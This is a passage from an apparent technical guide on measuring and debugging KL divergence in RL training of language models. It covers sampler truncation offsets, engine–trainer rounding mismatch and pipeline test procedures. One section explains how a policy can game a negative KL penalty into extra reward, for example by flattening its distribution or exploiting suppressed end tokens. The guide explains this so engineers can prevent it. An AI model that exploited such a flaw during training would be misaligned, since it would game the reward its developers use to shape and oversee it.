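- The surviving set comes from the current policy. In the NLPO algorithm of *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), it comes from a copy of the policy that the trainer refreshes only at intervals. Between refreshes, the current policy may give that set less than p.

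Top-k has no comparable cap. If the policy spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, top-k 50 would keep 1/3,000 of the probability, and the offset would be log 3,000 = 8.0 nats. Language models are rarely that uncertain, but a position where the top 50 tokens hold half the probability adds 0.69 nats. Min-p has a similar weakness, since many tokens just below its threshold can together hold a lot of probability.

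k3 conceals most of this offset too. Its correction term no longer averages to zero, because the truncated distribution rules out tokens that the reference allows. For identical models, the mean of k3 is −log Z + Z − 1, which is roughly (1 − Z)²/2. At Z = 0.95 that is 0.0013 nats, about a fortieth of what k1 reads.

The sampler–trainer KL has the same problem when the engine reports renormalised probabilities and the trainer computes full-vocabulary ones. *Stale but Stable* (2026), a study of training with outdated samples, avoids it by sampling at temperature 1 with top-p and top-k switched off. Its KL between trainer and engine was on the order of 0.001 nats. An offset of 0.051 would be about fifty times as large and would hide the numerical mismatch the chart is meant to show. On a k3 chart, an offset of 0.0013 would be about the same size as the mismatch and easy to mistake for it.

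Truncating each model separately doesn't solve the problem, because the two models can keep different tokens. In the exchanged example with top-p 0.8, the policy keeps A, B and C, but the reference keeps only A and B. The sampler draws C 22% of the time, and the truncated reference gives it a probability of zero, so the log-ratio for C is infinite. Both models need to keep the same set of tokens, so some trainers record the sampler's set and reuse it, as a later section explains.

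### Negative KL as a source of reward

A negative reading does more damage when the trainer uses it as a penalty, because subtracting a negative number adds to the reward. The July 2024 version of Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for its TRL library warns PPO users that exploiting such a generation bug can be much easier than learning what the grader rewards. It adds that nothing stops the reading from becoming so negative that the actual score hardly matters.

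In the exchanged example, k1 sums to about −77 nats over a 500-token response with top-k 2. At TRL's default coefficient of 0.05, this gives a bonus of 3.8, whereas a correct reading would have given a penalty of 2.5.

The guide's explanation for top-k matches the derivation above. The policy can flatten its distribution until the top tokens are less probable than they are under the reference, yet the sampler still picks them. It is less obvious how training would lead to this exploit, because rewarding a sampled token that has become less probable than under the reference pushes its probability back up, which reduces the bonus. But PPO also credits each token with the rewards that follow it, so it can favour prefixes after which the policy is flatter than the reference. The guide doesn't include a measured example, so it establishes that the incentive exists but not how often this has happened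 in practice.

### Suppressed end tokens

The guide's other example is a minimum response length. A language model ends a response by drawing a special end token, so the generation software enforces the minimum by blocking that token until the response is long enough. The code in *Understanding Logits Processors* (2025) sets the end token's score to minus infinity while the token count is below the minimum. This is truncation that discards a single token, which may be a likely one.

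Suppose the reference gives the end token a probability of 0.01 at some position, and training has raised it to 0.9 in the policy without changing the relative probabilities of the other tokens. Every other token is then 9.9 times less probable than under the reference. If a minimum length of 20 tokens prevents the sampler from drawing the end token there, k1 is log(0.10/0.99) = −2.29 nats whichever token it draws, while the true KL is 3.82 nats. At each such position, the trainer would add 2.3 to the reward when it should subtract 3.8. The text up to the minimum length would be unaffected, because the sampler renormalises over the same tokens in the same proportions. k3 would be 6.61 nats, so using it would penalise the policy, but too heavily.

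The versions of the guide differ on which way the end token's probability has to move. A Hugging Face forum question, *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, quotes a version in which the policy gives the end token a very high probability and all others a very low one. The July 2024 version reverses this. Only the version quoted on the forum gives a negative reading. If the policy makes the end token less likely, the other tokens gain probability and k1 rises, though in this example by no more than 0.01 nats.

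The quoted version also lists padding. When software generates several responses at once, it fills the shorter ones with padding tokens until the longest is finished. These tokens are not sampled from the policy, so unless the trainer masks them out, the policy can lower the reading by making them very improbable.

To avoid these problems, the guide recommended sampling with no top-k, top-p at 1.0 and no minimum length. It also suggested keeping the KL between 0 and 10, and its sample settings limit responses to 32 tokens. If that range is for KL summed over a response, as in TRL's PPO penalty, the offset from top-p 0.95 would be at most 1.6 nats at that length and could go unnoticed. On a 1,000-token response, the offset could be more than five times the recommended maximum.

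### TRL's current settings

TRL has changed a lot since then. In mid-2026, the documentation index of Hugging Face's *TRL* still listed a training FAQ but marked the PPO trainer as experimental. According to the documentation for Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the defaults now follow much of the old advice, with temperature and top-p at 1.0 and top-k and min-p switched off. The KL coefficient also defaults to zero, in which case the trainer doesn't log the KL. With a positive coefficient, the trainer uses k3, which cannot go negative, so the exploit in the old guide no longer works in that form.

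Truncation can still make the k3 reading wrong. The entries for top-p, top-k and min-p define these settings without mentioning KL, and users can pass the engine further options, including a list of tokens to suppress. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a collection of settings for reproducing published work, includes one recipe with top-p 0.99, top-k 100, a temperature of 0.99 and a KL coefficient of zero, so that recipe has no KL penalty to exploit.

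The PPO trainer, with its default k1 penalty, is closer to the setup the guide described, but Hugging Face lists no setting for top-p, top-k or minimum length in the trainer's own configuration. The trainer can also penalize responses that lack an end token, to encourage the model to finish. This penalty doesn't bias the KL reading because it changes the score without changing how tokens are sampled.

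### Truncation in other training runs

Some developers truncate on purpose. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) argues that top-p and top-k keep extremely improbable tokens from becoming training targets. It reports that using top-p, and restricting the trainer to the same tokens the sampler kept, helped keep the model's language consistent during reinforcement learning.

*Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning* (2026) also reports benefits from a form of top-p that adapts during training, with runs often reaching a given accuracy earlier than the baseline. But without a fallback that relaxed the truncation, training could improve at first, and then KL, log-ratios, entropy and gradient size could overshoot. Truncation could have distorted the KL and log-ratio readings, but the larger gradients suggest that training had also become less stable.

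Other runs truncate because of settings that nobody chose for training. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) surveys 19 trainers, three inference engines, and 123 technical reports and public recipes. It traces mismatched samplers to framework defaults, inherited generation settings and published recipes. Of the 55 entries that disclosed their training sampler, seven (13%) trained with an uncorrected mismatch in temperature or truncation. One framework, ROLL, samples with top-p 0.7, top-k 50 and a temperature of 0.95, but does not apply that temperature in the trainer. Several frameworks added corrections only in 2026.

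The same work compares 300-step runs of a 1.5B-parameter model, one per setting. With top-p 0.95 and top-k 512, the policy's entropy over the last 20 steps was 3.63. It was 0.69 with top-p at 1.0, and 0.54 when the trainer renormalised over the surviving tokens. The exact figures may not be repeatable, but the gap between 3.63 and the other two is large. The first run used importance weights based on the truncated distribution, which did not stop its entropy from rising. A policy with entropy that high probably gives the surviving tokens much less probability than the starting model did. If the trainer scored both models over the full vocabulary, this would lower k1, perhaps below zero, when the policy had drifted furthest.

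## How differences between engine and trainer enter the reading

Temperature and truncation change which tokens the engine draws. The engine and the trainer can also assign different log-probabilities to the same tokens, for two unrelated reasons. First, the engine may return log-probabilities from an earlier stage of sampling than the one at which it drew the token. This difference follows a formula, and the right settings remove it. Second, the two programs round their arithmetic differently, even when they compute the same quantity from the same weights. Rounding differences are irregular, and their size has to be measured.

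### Raw and processed log-probabilities

By default, vLLM returns log-probabilities computed before any penalties, temperature or truncation. This is the `raw_logprobs` setting of its `--logprobs-mode` option. The `processed_logprobs` setting returns the values after all of those steps, and two other settings return logits instead.

verl logs the sampler–trainer KL as the mean, over sampled tokens, of the engine's log-probability minus the trainer's, according to *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026). This is k1, and it estimates the KL from engine to trainer only if the engine drew the tokens from the distribution whose log-probabilities it returns.

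Suppose the engine in the running example samples with top-k 2 and returns raw log-probabilities. It draws token A with probability 0.706 but returns log 0.60, and the trainer also computes log 0.60. The values also match for token B, so k1, k2 and k3 are all exactly zero. But the truncated sampler's true KL to the policy is −log 0.85 = 0.163 nats.

The k1 readings below are for the running example without any rounding:

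| Sampler settings | Raw values, trainer scores the full policy | Processed values, trainer scores the full policy | Processed values, trainer applies the sampler's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no truncation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 0.5 | 0 | 0.140 | 0 |
| Top-k 2 | 0 | 0.163 | 0 |
| T = 0.5 and top-k 2 | 0 | 0.221 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column of readings show that the trainer is scoring the tokens under the distribution they were sampled from. The zeros in the first column look the same on a chart, but they show only that the engine and the trainer compute the same probabilities for the model.

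The hidden divergence can be much larger than the visible one. In *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, a 2B-parameter model sampled with top-k 20 and top-p 0.95 had a mean kept mass of 0.99, so the average of −log Z is at least −log 0.99, or 0.010 nats per token. This is ten times a rounding-only KL of 0.001, but a chart built on raw values would not show it. An importance weight calculated from raw values is also wrong, because it comes out as one when it should equal the kept mass.

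vLLM can itself be the source of inherited sampling settings, because its server loads default generation settings from the model's own folder unless the user sets `--generation-config` to `vllm`.

In August 2025, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that vLLM's V1 engine could not return the probabilities it had sampled from, and they wrote a patch so that it could. Wang's slides, *LLM RL Training-Rollout Mismatch* (2026), list the problem as fixed. A sampler–trainer KL logged by an unpatched pipeline from that period does not measure the effects of temperature or truncation.

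Raw values are better for checking whether the engine and trainer agree numerically, because sampling settings don't affect them. Checking whether the trainer is scoring the sampler's distribution requires processed values. At temperature 1, with no truncation or other processing, raw and processed values are the same.

### Why the same weights give different probabilities

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 gives 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because of this rounding, the result of a longer sum depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of adding 0.1 and 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰, which produces 0, while subtracting the large numbers from each other first produces 0.1. In another test, adding the same eight numbers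 in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

A language model computes each logit through many long sums, in its matrix multiplications, its attention layers and its normalisation steps. Several things change how the engine and the trainer carry out those sums:

- Batch size affects how a kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU, divides up a sum. A kernel is batch-invariant if its result for one sequence does not depend on how many others it processes at the same time. Most kernels for matrix multiplication are not.
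- The two programs use different kernels. Engines prefer libraries optimised for generation, such as FlashInfer, that trainers cannot use, according to *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The engine also generates one token at a time from stored intermediate results, whereas the trainer scores a whole response in one pass, so the matrices have different shapes.
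- The number format sets how much each step rounds off.
- The parallel layout decides which partial sums the GPUs combine. Wang notes that engines commonly split individual matrices across GPUs, while FSDP divides the model by layer. Changing the number of GPUs that share a matrix changes the order of addition.
- Expert routing can turn a tiny difference into a large one. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, or experts, and a rounding error can change which ones it selects. The two programs then run different parts of the model, and the effect carries through all the later layers.

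Even within the engine, log-probabilities can change with batch size. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of a matrix on its own and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and got different results for the same row. On a busy server, the number of simultaneous requests sets the batch size, so the same prefix can receive slightly different log-probabilities from one moment to the next. Using the engine's kernels in the trainer would therefore not be enough to bring the sampler–trainer KL to zero.

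Such variation is more likely to come from varying batch sizes than from GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* lists atomic additions, which add numbers in whatever order they arrive, among the possible causes. But a KL reading needs only forward passes, the computations that produce a language model's logits, and Thinking Machines Lab points out that these normally contain no atomic additions. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave identical bits every time.

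The effect of number format is easier to quantify. Most training uses BF16, a 16-bit format that can represent very large and very small numbers but has only 7 bits for precision. FP16 has a narrower range and 10 bits for precision. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the next number after 1 as about 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16. The steps widen as numbers grow, so storing a logit near 20 rounds it to the nearest 0.125 in BF16, while FP16 allows steps of about 0.016. The trainer and engine may also use different formats unintentionally, because vLLM by default runs models saved in the 32-bit format FP32 at FP16 precision.

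### From log-probability differences to KL

Let d be the engine's log-probability for a sampled token minus the trainer's. With no temperature or truncation in play, k3 for this token is

k3 = e^(−d) − 1 + d = d²/2 − d³/6 + …

The mean of k3 is the KL from engine to trainer. When the differences are small, the cubic and later terms hardly matter, so

KL(engine‖trainer) ≈ ½ × the mean of d².

A KL of 0.001 nats per token corresponds to a mean squared difference in log-probability of 0.002, so the typical (root-mean-square) difference is 0.045. This is about as large as the difference in log-probability between 0.50 and 0.48. The same reading could come from 0.2% of tokens differing by 1 nat while the rest match.

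| KL per token (nats) | Typical difference, if spread over all tokens | Share of tokens, if each differs by 1 | KL over 10,000 tokens (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.014 | 0.02% | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.2% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 2% | 100 |

The last column matters for long responses. A sum of 10 nats means the engine typically gives a 10,000-token response about 22,000 times the probability the trainer gives it, even though their distributions look almost identical at each token.

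The d²/2 rule only roughly approximates k3 at a difference of 1. It gives 0.5, while k3 is 0.37 if the engine gives the token the higher probability and 0.72 if the trainer does. The rule is not usable for larger differences.

The number of tokens needed for a reliable reading also depends on how the differences are distributed. Suppose the true KL is 0.001, the target standard error is 0.0001, and tokens are independent. k1 then needs about 200,000 tokens, because its individual values are typically 45 times the mean in magnitude. k3 needs only about 200 if the differences follow a normal distribution. If instead 0.2% of tokens differ by 1 in log-probability, k3 needs about 50,000, because the sample must include around 100 of these rare tokens.

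### How large the differences are in practice

In most published measurements, the engine and trainer agree closely on nearly every token and disagree widely on a few. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* lists the log-probabilities that both computed for eight consecutive tokens from Qwen3-8B, "The problem states that there exist real numbers", using BF16 and the same weights. Five of the eight match to three decimal places. The first token differs by 0.001 and "exist" by 0.008, but "that" differs by 0.133. Half the mean squared difference over the eight tokens is 0.0011, and "that" accounts for more than 99% of it.

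The two programs even had different top tokens at that position. The engine gave "that" a probability of 0.50, while the trainer gave it 0.44 and gave a colon followed by a line break 0.56. If those two continuations held all the probability in both programs, the exact KL at this position would be 0.008 nats, far below the log-ratio of 0.133 for "that". Random sampling would have drawn the colon about half the time, and its log-ratio of −0.117 would have cancelled most of the 0.133 on average. But this text came from greedy decoding, which always takes the engine's top token. At a near-tie, that is whichever token the engine's rounding has pushed ahead, so k1 on greedy text tends to be too high.

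*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* also tracks the differences through a training run of Qwen3-1.7B. The mean absolute difference in each batch was small, but the largest was often close to 1.0. These are described in the text as differences in probability, but the plotted quantity is defined as a difference in log-probability. By that definition, a difference of 1.0 means that one program gave the token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

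Yao and colleagues found much more extreme differences between vLLM and FSDP on Qwen2.5-32B, which is not a mixture-of-experts model. With the same weights, some tokens had a probability of 1 in vLLM and 0 in FSDP. These values are presumably rounded, since a true zero would make the KL infinite. If the real probabilities were 0.999 and 0.001, the log-ratio would be 6.9, and one such token in 10,000 would add 0.0007 nats to the mean of k1. Qi and colleagues found similar differences in a 1.5B model near the start of training, where the trainer's probability minus the engine's went as low as about −1.0 in the verl framework and −0.9 in Oat. They attribute the difference between verl and Oat to their training backends.

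These extremes appear in some setups but not others. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* compared a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one, which uses all its weights for every token. In the dense model, the differences in logits stayed close to zero, small enough for BF16 rounding to explain. Most differences in the mixture-of-experts model were also small, but there was a long tail of large ones, which grew heavier as the two programs chose different experts at more layers. Routing can't explain what Yao and colleagues saw in a dense model. The measurements come from different models and software, so they don't show what does.

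A single token can dominate the reading for a whole response. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, describes sequences in which one token had a probability above 0.4 under the sampler and as little as 0.01 under the trainer, while the others differed by about 0.001 on average. For probabilities of 0.4 and 0.01, k1 is 3.69, k2 is 6.80 and k3 is 2.71. In a 1,000-token response, this token would add 0.0037, 0.0068 or 0.0027 nats to the mean, respectively. A chart of the mean would show a modest KL but not that it came from one token.

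Logging the largest difference in each batch is the simplest way to spot such tokens. verl also logs the mean square of the trainer-to-engine probability ratio, minus one. When all the differences are small, this metric should be about twice the KL. A much higher value points to tokens that the trainer considers far more probable than the engine does. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* reports a mean square of 23 to 24 for a trained mixture-of-experts model, whereas close agreement would put it near 1. Tokens of the LongCat-Next kind can instead pull the metric well below twice the KL, because their ratio is close to zero and each adds less than 1 to the metric but several nats to k1.

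verl's mean absolute difference in probability is less sensitive to rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.0001 in one program and 0.00001 in the other has a log-ratio of 2.3, but its probabilities differ by less than 0.0001.

Changing the number format provides some evidence that rounding causes much of the mismatch. Qi and colleagues generated 32 answers to each question in two sets of competition mathematics problems, using temperature 1 and no top-p so that the engine and trainer distributions were comparable. They then scored the same tokens in the trainer with the same weights. The mismatch, measured from the log-ratio over whole responses, was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16. In BF16 it also worsened as responses got longer. FP16 has eight times the precision of BF16, so if every difference shrank eightfold, the spread of the log-ratios would also shrink eightfold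 and the KL about 64-fold. The measured factor of 24 is between 8 and 64, which is at least the right order of magnitude for a rounding effect.

Rounding can also change which tokens truncation keeps. In *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, the trainer computed its own top-k and top-p set. About 0.06% of the tokens the engine had sampled fell outside that set because small numerical differences had moved its boundary. A trainer that renormalised strictly over its own set would give those tokens a probability of zero, making their log-ratios infinite. The trainer avoided this by adding the sampled token to the set.

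### Why the mismatch grows when the policy is uncertain

The same numerical error has more effect on an uncertain prediction than on a confident one. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* expresses this with log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). If p is the trainer's probability for the sampled token and ε is the trainer's log-odds minus the engine's, the ratio of trainer to engine probability is exactly

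p + (1 − p)e^ε.

With ε = 0.1, this is 1.053 for a token at p = 0.5, but 1.0001 for one at p = 0.999. In measurements on a mixture-of-experts model before training, ε hardly depended on confidence. Its median stayed at zero, and its spread changed by less than a factor of two as 1 − p varied over six orders of magnitude.

For small ε, the log-ratio is about (1 − p)ε. If the size of ε is independent of p, the half-mean-square rule then gives

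KL(engine‖trainer) ≈ ½ × mean of (1 − p)² × mean of ε².

The average of (1 − p)² is 0.363 for the policy in the running example and 0.030 for a more confident policy with probabilities (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). The same numerical errors would therefore produce a sampler–trainer KL about twelve times as high for the first policy. This estimate leaves out the rare large errors, but it implies that the sampler–trainer KL can rise or fall over a run because the policy has become less or more certain, even if the software hasn't changed. Plotting the policy's entropy next to the KL helps to distinguish this effect from a software change.

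### Mixed scores in the KL to reference

Rounding differences enter the KL to reference directly if a pipeline takes the policy's log-probabilities from the engine and the reference's from the trainer. This is tempting because the engine has already computed the policy's values while generating. Write e for the policy as the engine computes it and π for the same policy in the trainer. Then k1 for a sampled token is

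log e(y) − log ref(y) = [log e(y) − log π(y)] + [log π(y) − log ref(y)].

If the engine samples at temperature 1 without truncation, the average of the first bracket is the sampler–trainer KL, and the pipeline adds all of it to the KL to reference. If the sampler–trainer KL were 0.001 nats per token, the pipeline would report 0.001 instead of zero for a policy identical to the reference. This is small next to the drift of 0.094 in the running example, but it could be most of the reading early in a run, when the policy has barely moved.

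The effect is larger when the trainer sums the KL over a response and uses it as a penalty. Over 10,000 tokens, a mismatch of 0.001 nats per token adds 10 nats. With a coefficient of 0.05, the trainer subtracts 0.5 from the reward, which is half the reward for a correct answer if the grader awards 1. A 1,000-token response would lose only 0.05, so the mismatch acts as an unintended penalty on length.

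Comparing k1 with k3 can expose truncation, but it does not help here because the tokens come from e, so both estimators have the same mean, KL(e‖ref). Their means differ if the pipeline instead scores the policy in the trainer and the reference in an engine. For identical models with a mismatch of 0.001, k1 would then average −0.001 and k3 about +0.001.

Scoring both models in the trainer removes the first bracket. The tokens still come from e instead of π, but rounding errors have no obvious preferred direction, so their effects on the average should largely cancel over many positions. The earlier example, where a small shift in the sampler caused a much larger error in the KL to reference, was different because the shift always moved probability onto the same token. The first bracket does not cancel over positions either, because its expected value at each one is a KL divergence, which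 is never negative.

If the engine in a mixed pipeline also truncates and returns processed values, the KL reading includes both the rounding error and the −log Z offset from the previous section.

The update KL also picks up differences between engine and trainer in bypass mode, where the engine's log-probabilities stand in for those of the policy before the update. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* compared bypass mode with recomputing these log-probabilities in the trainer, using a run with bitwise alignment as the baseline. In bypass mode, both k1 and k3 rose noticeably. With recomputation, they stayed close to the baseline for the first 700 steps even though the engine and trainer still disagreed, because the trainer computed both sets of log-probabilities used in the KL.

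## Testing a pipeline with two identical policies

Before the first update, the policy and the reference policy have the same weights, loaded in both the inference engine and the trainer. Every KL should therefore be zero, apart from rounding differences between the two programs. This is the best time to test the code that produces the readings, because engineers rarely know the correct KL in advance at any later stage of a run.

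The test needs a fixed set of responses, each saved with its prompt, token IDs, engine log-probabilities and sampling settings. Only one thing should change between runs. vLLM's *Debugging*, a guide to the vime training framework, describes an option that saves each batch of responses and another that feeds a saved batch to the trainer without starting the engine. An engineer can then change how the trainer divides the model across GPUs and score the same tokens again.

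Testing the trainer alone is worthwhile before suspecting the engine. *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, a thread on vLLM's forum, describes a team whose training got worse after an engine upgrade. The team suspected the stage at which vLLM computed the log-probabilities it returned, but changing the stage hardly affected the reward curve. The cause was the trainer's checkpoint loading.

### Policy and reference in the trainer

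Load the same weights as policy and reference, and have the trainer score the saved tokens with both. If the two passes do the same arithmetic, k1, k2 and k3 are all exactly zero, whichever sampler produced the tokens. Even a reading of 10⁻⁶ means that the passes differed somewhere. There are several common causes:

- Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, is active. The reading then changes each time the trainer repeats the scoring.
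- The passes use different padding or number the token positions differently. Scoring one response at a time, without padding, should remove the difference.
- The policy has an adapter (a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model) that already affects its output. Switching the adapter off should bring the reading to zero.
- The passes use different batch sizes or parallel layouts, which changes the rounding.
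- The two copies have different weights. Comparing the weights directly will settle this.

NVIDIA's *DTensor Tensor Parallel Accuracy Issue* describes a batch-size fault in the NeMo RL framework. The trainer scored the same tokens with the same policy twice, once before the update and once during it. The ratio of the two probabilities should have been exactly 1, but it wasn't because the trainer processed a different number of responses at a time in each pass. Matching the two sizes brought the ratio back to 1. The fault affected DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B but not Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so a pipeline that passes with one model needs testing again with the next. Parallel layout also affected results, as a reward model's validation loss was 0.6035 on one GPU and 0.5864 when four GPUs split each matrix.

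vLLM's guide also requires exact equality at the first step, and blames most failures on non-deterministic kernels in the trainer. With some software versions, the trainer needs a particular attention setting to avoid them.

The KL reading can be zero even when both passes share a fault, such as the wrong temperature or token positions that are all off by one. The guide therefore includes a check on the size of the log-probabilities. An average above 1 nat in magnitude is suspicious, and an average of 0.8 for an instruction-tuned model may mean that the prompts don't follow the chat format it was trained on. Another useful test is to add a little noise to one copy's weights and confirm that the reading changes.

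### Engine and trainer at temperature 1

The next step is to compare the engine's saved log-probabilities with the trainer's, using responses sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, penalties or a minimum length. The reading will usually be slightly above zero because of rounding. This value is the rounding floor for that combination of model, software and hardware, and later readings can be compared with it.

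An exact zero in this test is suspicious unless the pipeline has bitwise alignment. In bypass mode, verl's *Rollout Correction Helper Module* (2025) copies the engine's log-probabilities into the field that normally holds the trainer's, so comparing the two fields would always give zero. verl's bypass-mode diagnostics instead compare the engine with the policy as it trains, so they measure the sampler–trainer KL only until the first gradient step.

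NVIDIA's *Add New Models* recommends testing responses of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens and batches of 1, 8 and 32, and repeating the tests, for example ten times. It averages e^|d| over the sampled tokens, where d is the difference between the two programs' log-probabilities for a token. A perfect match gives 1, and the guide recommends investigating values above 1.05 if both programs use the same precision.

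That limit of 1.05 can correspond to different KLs. If every token differs by the same amount, the difference is 0.049 nats and the KL is 0.0012 nats by the half-mean-square rule. The metric is also 1.05 if 2.9% of tokens differ by 1 nat and the rest match, but the KL is then roughly 0.015 nats. verl's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) uses the mean difference in probability instead. It gives 0.005 as the upper end of the normal range and treats anything above 0.01 as a precision fault in the engine.

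If the reading is too high, the engine can rescore its own text in a single pass. NVIDIA provides a script that compares the new scores with the ones the engine computed during generation. A large difference means the fault is inside the engine. After an engine upgrade, the previous version is also a useful reference. *vLLM V0 to V1* describes rerunning the same workload on the old engine and leaving the training objective unchanged until the two engines matched.

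### Production sampling settings

The next step is to switch on the production temperature, then truncation, saving a new set of responses after each change. The engine must now return processed log-probabilities, since a mismatch in the settings would not show up in raw ones. Sampling with top-k 1 at temperature 1 is a quick way to confirm that it does. Only one token is possible at each position, so every processed log-probability should be exactly zero.

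If the trainer applies the same settings as the sampler, the reading should stay near the rounding floor. The floor may shift a little, since a lower sampling temperature makes predictions more confident. If the trainer instead scores the full policy at temperature 1, the reading rises well above the floor.

The log-ratios of individual tokens show which setting is responsible. Truncation raises the engine's log-probability by −log Z, the kept-mass offset, so the log-ratio is never negative, apart from rounding. With a temperature mismatch, the log-ratio is (1/T − 1) log π(y) minus a constant for that position. For T below 1, this is positive for likely tokens and negative for unlikely ones. At T = 0.5 in the running example, it is 0.32 for token A and −2.16 for token D.

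NVIDIA warns that its metric can miss tokens the engine cannot draw, because they never appear in the engine's text. A stricter test repeats the measurement on text sampled from the trainer's distribution and averages the two results, though NVIDIA finds the first measurement sufficient in practice. A check that takes less compute is the mean ratio of trainer to engine probability over tokens drawn from the engine's reported distribution. This mean equals the total probability that the trainer gives to tokens the engine can draw, so it is 1 if nothing is missing and 0.85 with top-k 2 in the running example.

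### Weights, tokens and alignment

A pipeline can pass all of these tests even if the trainer never sends its weights to the engine, because both programs start from the same checkpoint. To test synchronisation, you can change the trainer's weights, for instance by adding a little noise, then send them to the engine, sample new responses and compare log-probabilities again. If synchronisation works, the reading should return to the floor.

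If it doesn't, the transfer may have skipped or rearranged some weights. NVIDIA reports that rearranged weights tend to produce very wrong text, whereas weights the engine fails to refresh can make the error grow during training. vLLM's guide suggests saving every parameter the engine receives and comparing it with the checkpoint.

Tokenisation errors arise when the engine returns text and the trainer converts it back into tokens. The same string can often be split in several ways, so the trainer may score tokens that the engine never sampled. Comparing the engine's token IDs with the trainer's reveals these errors, and passing the IDs directly to the trainer prevents them.

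Alignment errors arise because the logits at one position predict the token at the next. If the trainer is off by one, it scores each token against the wrong prediction, and most log-ratios become very large. The scoring mask also needs checking. It should exclude the prompt, the padding and any text inserted by a tool, but include the end token if the engine sampled it.

### What each fault looks like

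A histogram of the log-ratios and a plot of them against token position are more informative than their mean. In this table, the log-ratio is the engine's log-probability minus the trainer's.

| Pattern | Likely fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or positive on almost every token | Only the engine renormalises after truncation | Switch truncation off |
| Sign depends on how likely the token is | Different temperatures | Set both to 1 |
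| Several nats on most tokens | Misaligned positions or wrong weights | Compare token IDs, then weights |
| A few extreme tokens, scattered | Expert routing, other numerical errors or re-tokenised text | Compare token IDs, then expert choices |
| Extreme values at the start or end of responses | Wrong mask or end token | Print the tokens next to the mask |
| Larger at later positions | Attention, caching or position numbering | Switch off engine optimisations in turn |
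| Larger at later training steps | Weights the engine does not refresh | Compare the weights after an update |
| k1 negative over many batches | Reported log-probabilities are not the sampler's | Check the engine's reporting mode |

Only a per-token plot, not a sum over responses, properly shows whether the KL reading grows with length. verl's guide describes a length-related bug in the attention code that vLLM used in 2025. The bug appeared with long texts on certain GPUs, and switching off the cascade attention optimisation avoided it.

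verl-omni's *Common Pitfalls*, a guide to reinforcement learning for image generators, isolates a position-numbering fault in a similar way. It compares the KL at the first step with one engine option on and off, keeping everything else the same. After the fix, the two readings should agree to within about 0.00003 nats.

A persistently negative k1 is the most specific of these signs. If e is the distribution the engine reports and μ is the one it samples from, the identity from the first section gives

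mean k1 = KL(μ‖π) − KL(μ‖e).

Here π is whatever distribution the trainer computes. If the engine reports the distribution it samples from, the last term is zero and the mean cannot be negative. A negative mean therefore shows that the sampler is closer to the trainer's distribution than to the reported one.

This can happen when an engineer fixes only half of the problem. Suppose the trainer correctly applies the sampler's temperature of 0.5, but the engine still returns raw log-probabilities. In the running example, k1 is then −0.140. If the trainer and engine both use top-k 2 and the trainer renormalises, k1 is −0.163. The error is again hard to spot from k3, because its readings of 0.090 and 0.014 are plausible.

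*Rollout Correction* (Li, 2025) notes that verl's `kl` metric can be negative and says this means the inference engine is less confident than the trainer. In a correct pipeline, only noise can make the metric negative.

### Telling a small reading from noise

The standard error of k1 over n independent tokens is the typical difference in log-probability divided by √n. With a typical difference of 0.045 and 2,000 tokens, the standard error is 0.001, as large as the KL, so any k1 reading between about −0.001 and 0.003 would be normal. With 200,000 tokens, a reading of −0.001 would be clear evidence of a fault.

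Over the same 2,000 tokens, the standard error of k3 is about 0.00003 if the differences follow a normal distribution, and about 0.0005 if the KL comes from 0.2% of tokens differing by 1 nat.

Scoring faults are usually far larger than this. Top-p 0.95 can cause an offset of up to 0.051 nats, which is about 50 times the standard error of k1 over 2,000 tokens. A short test can therefore detect mismatched settings, but measuring the rounding floor requires k3 or a much larger sample.

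These figures assume that tokens are independent, but errors within a response may be correlated. If responses have similar lengths, it is safer to compute the mean for each response, then estimate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of those means by the square root of the number of responses.

Reusing saved tokens also reduces noise. If an engineer changes a trainer setting from A to B, the change in k1 is the mean of log π_A(y) − log π_B(y). The engine's log-probabilities cancel, so the engineer can detect even a small effect.

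One clean result does not rule out an intermittent fault. With a Qwen3 model, NVIDIA saw spikes in its e^|d| metric that did not reliably reappear, even when the batch and configuration were the same. It is therefore worth repeating the test and continuing to log the mismatch during training.

### Diagnostics in ms-swift and verl

The ms-swift and verl frameworks log similar mismatch diagnostics. According to ms-swift's *Training-Inference-Mismatch*, the flag `--log_rollout_offpolicy_metrics` records them without changing the loss. In verl, `calculate_log_probs` must be switched on so that the engine returns its log-probabilities. Below, ρ is the trainer's probability for a token divided by the engine's, and w is the importance weight that the trainer applies.

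| Diagnostic | Definition | If the programs match | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
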